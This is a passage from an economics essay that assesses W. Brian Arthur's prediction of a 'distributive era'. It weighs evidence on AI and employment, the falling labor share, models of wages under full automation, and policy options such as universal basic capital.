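The length of the lag depends partly on how quickly businesses adopt the technology. Goolsbee (2018), in *Public Policy in an AI Economy*, imagines that self-driving vehicles eliminate the jobs of all 3.5 million US truck, bus and taxi drivers. Spread over 15 years, the losses would come to a little over 19,000 jobs a month, in an economy where about 5.1 million people a month were already leaving or losing a job. Over two years they would come to about 146,000 a month, which Goolsbee agrees would be significant. He expects high upfront costs and people's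 habits to slow adoption. Waymo's 3,000 cars are so far consistent with slow adoption.

### The occupations Arthur named

Arthur wrote the essay in 2011, when US unemployment was about 9 percent. Employers added roughly 25 million jobs between then and 2025, and unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. His prediction that fewer people would have work has not come true in the 15 years since.

Arthur's list of disappearing occupations is more accurate. Typists, telephone operators and travel agents have continued to decline, and so have bookkeeping clerks, although there are still more than a million of them. But he also said that the number of paralegals had fallen, and official counts show the opposite. The United States had roughly 250,000 paralegals around the time he wrote and well over 300,000 a decade later.

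The other exception is radiologists. Arthur said in 2017 that algorithms were already replacing them, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had made a similar forecast a year earlier, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. The United States now has a shortage of them, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, partly because an aging population needs more scans. Regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but Arthur and Hinton both treated the automation of one task, reading scans, as the loss of the whole job. A radiologist also checks findings against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, discusses them with others and signs the report.

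### Early evidence on AI

Economists disagree about whether generative AI has begun to change this pattern. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, summarizes his evidence. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and the employment rate among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. An AI company has reason to play down job losses, but McCrory was contradicting his own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment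 to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

Other researchers have found signs that hiring has weakened for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, used records from a large payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

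These findings can be consistent with McCrory's. A graduate who cannot find work as an analyst and takes a job in a restaurant is not unemployed, so the loss does not appear in the unemployment rate. The decline may also have other causes, such as a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic. If AI is responsible, Arthur was right that digital processes would reduce white-collar work, at least for people starting out.

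The Economic Policy Institute argues that AI is unlikely to directly threaten jobs or wages. It attributes slow pay growth since 1979 to policies that weakened unions, let the minimum wage erode and tolerated high unemployment. Blaming technology, it says, gives the people responsible for those policies an excuse. It recommends strengthening workers' bargaining power in general rather than writing labor policy specifically for AI. The institute bases its argument on the history of earlier technologies and concedes that AI could be different.

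### If AI can do the new jobs too

The reinstatement effect requires new tasks that people do better, or at least more cheaply, than machines. Earlier machines left plenty of these, because each was good at only a few things. In 2015 Autor still thought the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense were "immense". Generative AI has since begun to draft contracts and write programs. Reinstatement stops if a general AI system can learn a new task as soon as a company thinks of it, because the company then has no need to hire a person for it.

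Autor and Salomons describe a model of this kind by the economist Daniel Susskind. Automation gradually spreads to every task, no new work for people appears, and workers end up impoverished. People could still find work, because computing power costs money and machines might earn more doing other work. But wages could not rise above the price of the machine. If a company can pay $2 to rent an AI system that does an hour of a person's work equally well, it will not pay the person more than $2 for that hour. The comparison with horses holds only in this situation, where even full employment would not give people access to what the economy produces.

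Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, replies that customers often want a person to do the work even when a machine can. In the group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), he points out that hotels and restaurants still hire pianists, although player pianos have been able to play music from paper rolls since the 1890s. Sound films put cinema musicians out of work, but the United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most in records that go back to at least 1850. Ozimek also conjectures that people buy more human contact as they get richer. If so, the wealth that AI creates would increase demand for waiters, salespeople and carers.

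Unlike an argument from human skill, this one does not weaken as AI improves, because customers are paying partly for the presence of a person. But nobody knows how large the demand is, and Ozimek admits that it is hard to quantify. Musicians make up only about one in 800 American workers. Arthur also expects work that needs human empathy to survive, such as kindergarten teaching and social work, but thinks there will be fewer jobs overall. Demand also depends heavily on who has money to spend. Most of a waiter's customers today earn wages, and if AI drove those wages down, the waiter's job would depend on how many restaurant meals the owners of the machines chose to buy.

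## Whether distribution now matters more than production

Arthur's case for a distributive era also depends on his premise that output is already sufficient. An economy reaches what he calls the Keynes point when it produces enough for everyone, but jobs no longer give everyone access to what is produced. In 2017 he thought the United States had reached this point. In the distributive era that follows, who gets what matters more than how much the economy produces.

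### Arthur's arithmetic

His evidence that output is sufficient is a single division. Arthur took total US household income and shared it equally among all households:

$8.495 trillion ÷ 116 million households ≈ $73,000 per household

He considered this enough for "a decent middle-class life".

The median household income in 2025 was $87,460, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). The median is the income of the household in the middle, but Arthur's division gives the mean, which very high incomes raise. In recent years the mean has been roughly 40 percent above the median, so an equal share would now be a little over $120,000 before tax. Part of the increase since 2017 is inflation, but by Arthur's test the country still produces enough.

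The calculation covers one rich country. World output per person is only about $14,000 a year, and a sizable share of that goes to investment and government.

Arthur's average also assumes that output would stay the same if households shared it equally. Under equal sharing, a household that earned an extra $1,000 would keep less than a thousandth of a cent of it. Few people would then work overtime or start a business, and output would soon fall. Arthur expected "some version of a Scandinavian solution", in which capitalists guide production and governments guide distribution, and did not propose equal sharing. His average shows that poverty in the United States is not due to a lack of total output, but not how much income a government could redistribute before output suffered.

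### How much is enough

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published during the Depression, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. There were major wars and the population grew substantially, yet US output per person is now more than seven times its 1930 level. Keynes also suggested that people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, but employees of private US businesses still work about 34 hours a week on average.

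One reason may lie in Keynes's own distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have, but feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them ahead of others. Keynes thought that absolute needs could be met fairly soon, but that the desire for superiority might be insatiable because it rises with the general standard of living.

If "enough" refers to absolute needs such as food, a warm home and basic medical care, the United States probably produced enough long before 2017, since output per person roughly tripled between 1960 and that year. The Keynes point would then have little to do with the second economy. If "enough" includes relative needs, such as a house with the best view in town, no economy can produce enough, because doubling everyone's income does not create more of those houses. Many needs fall between the two.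 Medical care costs more as doctors learn to treat more diseases, but few people would call treatment for a newly treatable cancer a matter of status.

Arthur's term also implies that Keynes shared a worry that is mostly Arthur's own, that people might lose access to plentiful goods because jobs had become scarce. This worry barely appears in Keynes's 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which describes technological unemployment as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Keynes's lasting concern was how people would fill their free time. He also thought that the pursuit of wealth would have to continue for at least another hundred years, because it would bring about abundance.

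### Three claims that Arthur runs together

When Arthur announces a distributive era, he is making three claims:

- Distribution matters more than it used to.
- Growth matters less.
- Jobs are ceasing to be the main means of access to what the economy produces.

Distribution can become more important while growth matters as much as ever. Median household income reached a record in 2025 while lower earners lost ground (Contreras, 2026). Official estimates cited by Equitable Growth (2026), an inequality research organization, show that real income rose by 1.5 percent for the poorest fifth of households, against 2.1 percent overall. The typical household's income has risen by only 2.5 percent since 2019, according to CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025*. Poor and typical households would benefit from both a larger share and faster growth. Growth also makes redistribution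 easier. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year for 30 years, a government that takes a constant fraction of income ends up with 81 percent more to spend.

Growth could also matter less without distribution mattering more. If everyone in a country had the same comfortable income, people might reasonably prefer free time to more output, and they would have little reason to argue over how income was divided.

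Jobs could lose their central role without either of the other changes. In a country of pensioners, most people live on savings and transfers, but they still depend on growth to fund these and may be content with how the country divides its income. Arthur points out that jobs took on this role only two or three centuries ago, and that before then people relied on farm labor, small workshops, piecework or inheritance. Other arrangements are clearly possible, but most American households of working age still live mainly on wages, so the claim about jobs has the least support so far.

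### Whether the winners pay

Standard economics has a way to separate efficiency from distribution. Suppose that deregulating air travel is worth $100 million a year to the big airlines and their passengers, and costs small airlines and remote towns $40 million. The winners could pay the losers $50 million, and everyone would be better off. Economists can therefore recommend the reform for its efficiency and leave governments to arrange the payment.

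Arthur replies that in the United States and Britain the losers have rarely been compensated. They used to find other jobs, but he thinks that has become difficult. The former factory workers who lost out to Chinese imports fit his description. He also doubts the theory's claim about efficiency, because in an unregulated market a firm that gets ahead can lock in its advantage.

This is a good objection to judging a policy only by its total gain. But efficiency still matters, because the net gain of $60 million makes it possible to compensate the losers and leave the winners better off. A country that blocks the reform protects the remote towns but has less to spend on everyone else.

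Arthur calls production an economic and engineering problem and distribution a political one. Nearly everyone wants more output from the same resources, so specialists can compare methods and pick the one that works best. With distribution, a larger share for one group means a smaller share for another, and no experiment can show who ought to have it. He therefore expected political upheaval to last until countries settled how people would get access to output. The two problems overlap more than he suggests, since building a power line takes political permission and predicting how much a tax will raise is a technical problem.

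### How workers can lose out and keep their jobs

Distribution can worsen without mass unemployment. Suppose that output doubles while the labor share, the fraction of income paid to workers, falls from 60 to 30 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labor share | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 140 |

If the number of workers stays the same, so does the average wage. Nobody has lost a job, but owners have taken the whole gain. Workers who own shares, for instance through a pension fund, get some of it.

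The labor share has been falling, though not nearly this fast. According to BLS, it was 53.0 percent in US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the 20th century. If the share falls from 60 to 53 percent, output has to grow by about 13 percent to keep total wages level. Over the latest year, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent, less than the 2.1 percent rise in output per hour, while hours worked edged up.

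The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the labor share at 53.8 percent for the end of 2025, but it has since revised its data, so the size of this year's drop is uncertain. The statistic also counts executives' pay as labor income, so it doesn't measure inequality among employees. It doesn't show why the share fell, either. Autor and Salomons linked productivity growth to a lower labor share, but weaker unions or more powerful companies could also reduce it.

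### Wages when computers can do everything

Economists have begun to model what would happen to this share if AI could do all work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power ("compute"). He also assumes that compute grows without limit and markets are competitive.

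The model separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, but it can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of supplementary work. AGI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human because automating it would use compute that is worth more elsewhere.

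In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes a sum:

output = A × (compute + human labor measured in compute)

Here A is the output of one unit of compute. A worker who does the work of five units of compute earns 5A. If the whole workforce is equivalent to 100 units, labor receives half of all income when the economy has 100 units of compute, 10 percent when it has 900, and 1 percent when it has 9,900. Total wages stay at 100A, while the income from compute grows from 100A to 9,900A.

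The decline in the labor share could take a long time to begin. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. The labor share would stay high until computing capacity had grown vastly, unless AI could do the same work with far fewer operations than a brain.

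Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. Otherwise workers could set up an AI-free zone, produce what people produced before, and earn more. This result holds only if compute and labor are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, workers in the zone might not be able to afford them.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Wages could fall between now and full automation, as they have in the past when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop markets from paying workers what their work is worth. Restrepo expects sudden wage losses in some occupations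 if the main obstacle to automation is missing algorithms, because companies would adopt each new algorithm immediately. If the main obstacle is a shortage of compute, he expects wages to adjust gradually.

Restrepo's model supports Arthur's claim that distribution will matter more, without assuming that jobs run out. It does not support the claim that growth matters less, because in the model the growth of compute is what makes society richer.

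### Spreading the income from capital

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither is much use without the other. For example, a warehouse with 100 robots gains little from another thousand copies of the program that controls them.

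In this model, human thinking stays scarce and workers keep a substantial share of income as long as some essential tasks require people. "Transformative AI" means that software can do every essential task. Companies can copy that software onto any hardware they have, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its share of income approaches 100 percent, while the shares of labor and software approach zero.

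Inequality would then depend on who owns physical capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. They compare several policies:

| Policy | Who owns the capital | Effect on income inequality after full automation |
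|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone owns part of it | Lower |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as a basic income | Existing owners | Lower |
| Consumption tax, paid out as a basic income | Existing owners | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as a basic income | Existing owners | No lasting effect |

Universal basic capital gives each person a right, which they cannot sell, to part of the economy's capital income. Universal basic income pays everyone cash regularly, without conditions. If capital income rises from 100 to 1,000, a fund that owns a fifth of the capital raises its payments from 20 to 200. A basic income that starts at 20 stays there unless lawmakers index it to capital income, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against that. The software tax could raise useful revenue at first, but it would fall on a shrinking share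 of income.

All of these policies are harder for one country to carry out alone, because owners can move capital abroad. The model leaves out much of how markets and people behave, so it shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The comparison covers only futures in which people, not AI systems, remain in control of the economy.

### Who owns external intelligence

Arthur was less worried about ownership, because he thought that external intelligence and data were hard to own. This is hard to reconcile with his theory of increasing returns. His standard example is the VHS video recorder, which took a small early lead over Betamax. Rental shops then stocked more VHS tapes, so more people bought VHS machines, until the market was locked in to what he considers the worse product. In the a16z podcast he said that in the very long run one or two companies tend to dominate even ordinary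 industries. He added that a lock-in lasts only until a new technology makes it obsolete, but that still means a succession of dominant firms.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence for Arthur's optimism. The best of them, made in China, are only some months behind the leading AI companies' models. If that continues, no company can charge much for a year-old capability. But a lead of a few months can still be worth a lot to customers who need the best system available.

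A free model also needs a computer to run on. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, and most of that revenue comes from data centers. These margins fit the prediction that the income will go to hardware makers rather than software makers, though they may shrink as competitors build more chips. Even if Arthur is right that intelligence is hard to own, he could be wrong to find that reassuring, because the income could still go to the companies that make the hardware.

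### Arthur's political forecasts

Arthur made several predictions about the distributive era, mostly without dates. One was that "we will almost certainly have a basic income". No country has permanently introduced one, according to Growiec and colleagues, although in trials the payments have generally done little to discourage work. He also expected shorter working weeks, but the average week in private US businesses has barely changed since 2017.

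Arthur's expectation that free-market ideas would lose support has held up better. The United States has raised tariffs and subsidized chip factories, and politicians in both parties have defended such measures by saying they would create jobs. This also fits his forecast that governments would judge policies by employment, but rivalry with China was another strong motive. China has moved the other way on one point, declining in July 2026 to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

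Arthur was also right that populism would last. Donald Trump won a second term in 2024, and populist parties have gained votes in Germany, France and Britain. Arthur attributed the anger largely to workers replaced by digital processes, but these parties have campaigned heavily on immigration, and their success alone does not show that automation caused the anger. He also expected new parties with a Scandinavian-style program for sharing output, but they have not become a major force in the United States.

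### The economists' statement of July 2026

Concern about who will benefit from AI is now common among economists. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned in a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized the statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, almost 2,000 people had signed it, including some as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

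The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people and benefiting society. Their statement mentions no specific policy, such as a basic income or a tax, and Axios attributes the broad agreement partly to this vagueness. Agrawal went further in his own comment, saying that whether AI raises living standards widely or concentrates wealth depends on how societies redesign their political and economic systems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed, called for democratic choices rather than leaving the outcome to market forces, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

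The signatories' remedy, unlike Arthur's, is AI that complements people. This would keep people's work valuable, so wages could go on distributing much of what the economy produces. Arthur assumes that wages are losing this role and that access to output "needs to change again". Daron Acemoglu, who signed, thinks the choice is still open but that the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

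John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers have no idea yet what they would be doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is strongest against attempts to choose which kinds of AI a company may develop. It applies less to a public fund that owns shares in many companies, because nobody would have to predict whether capital income will soar. The fund would pay out more if it did and little if it didn't.
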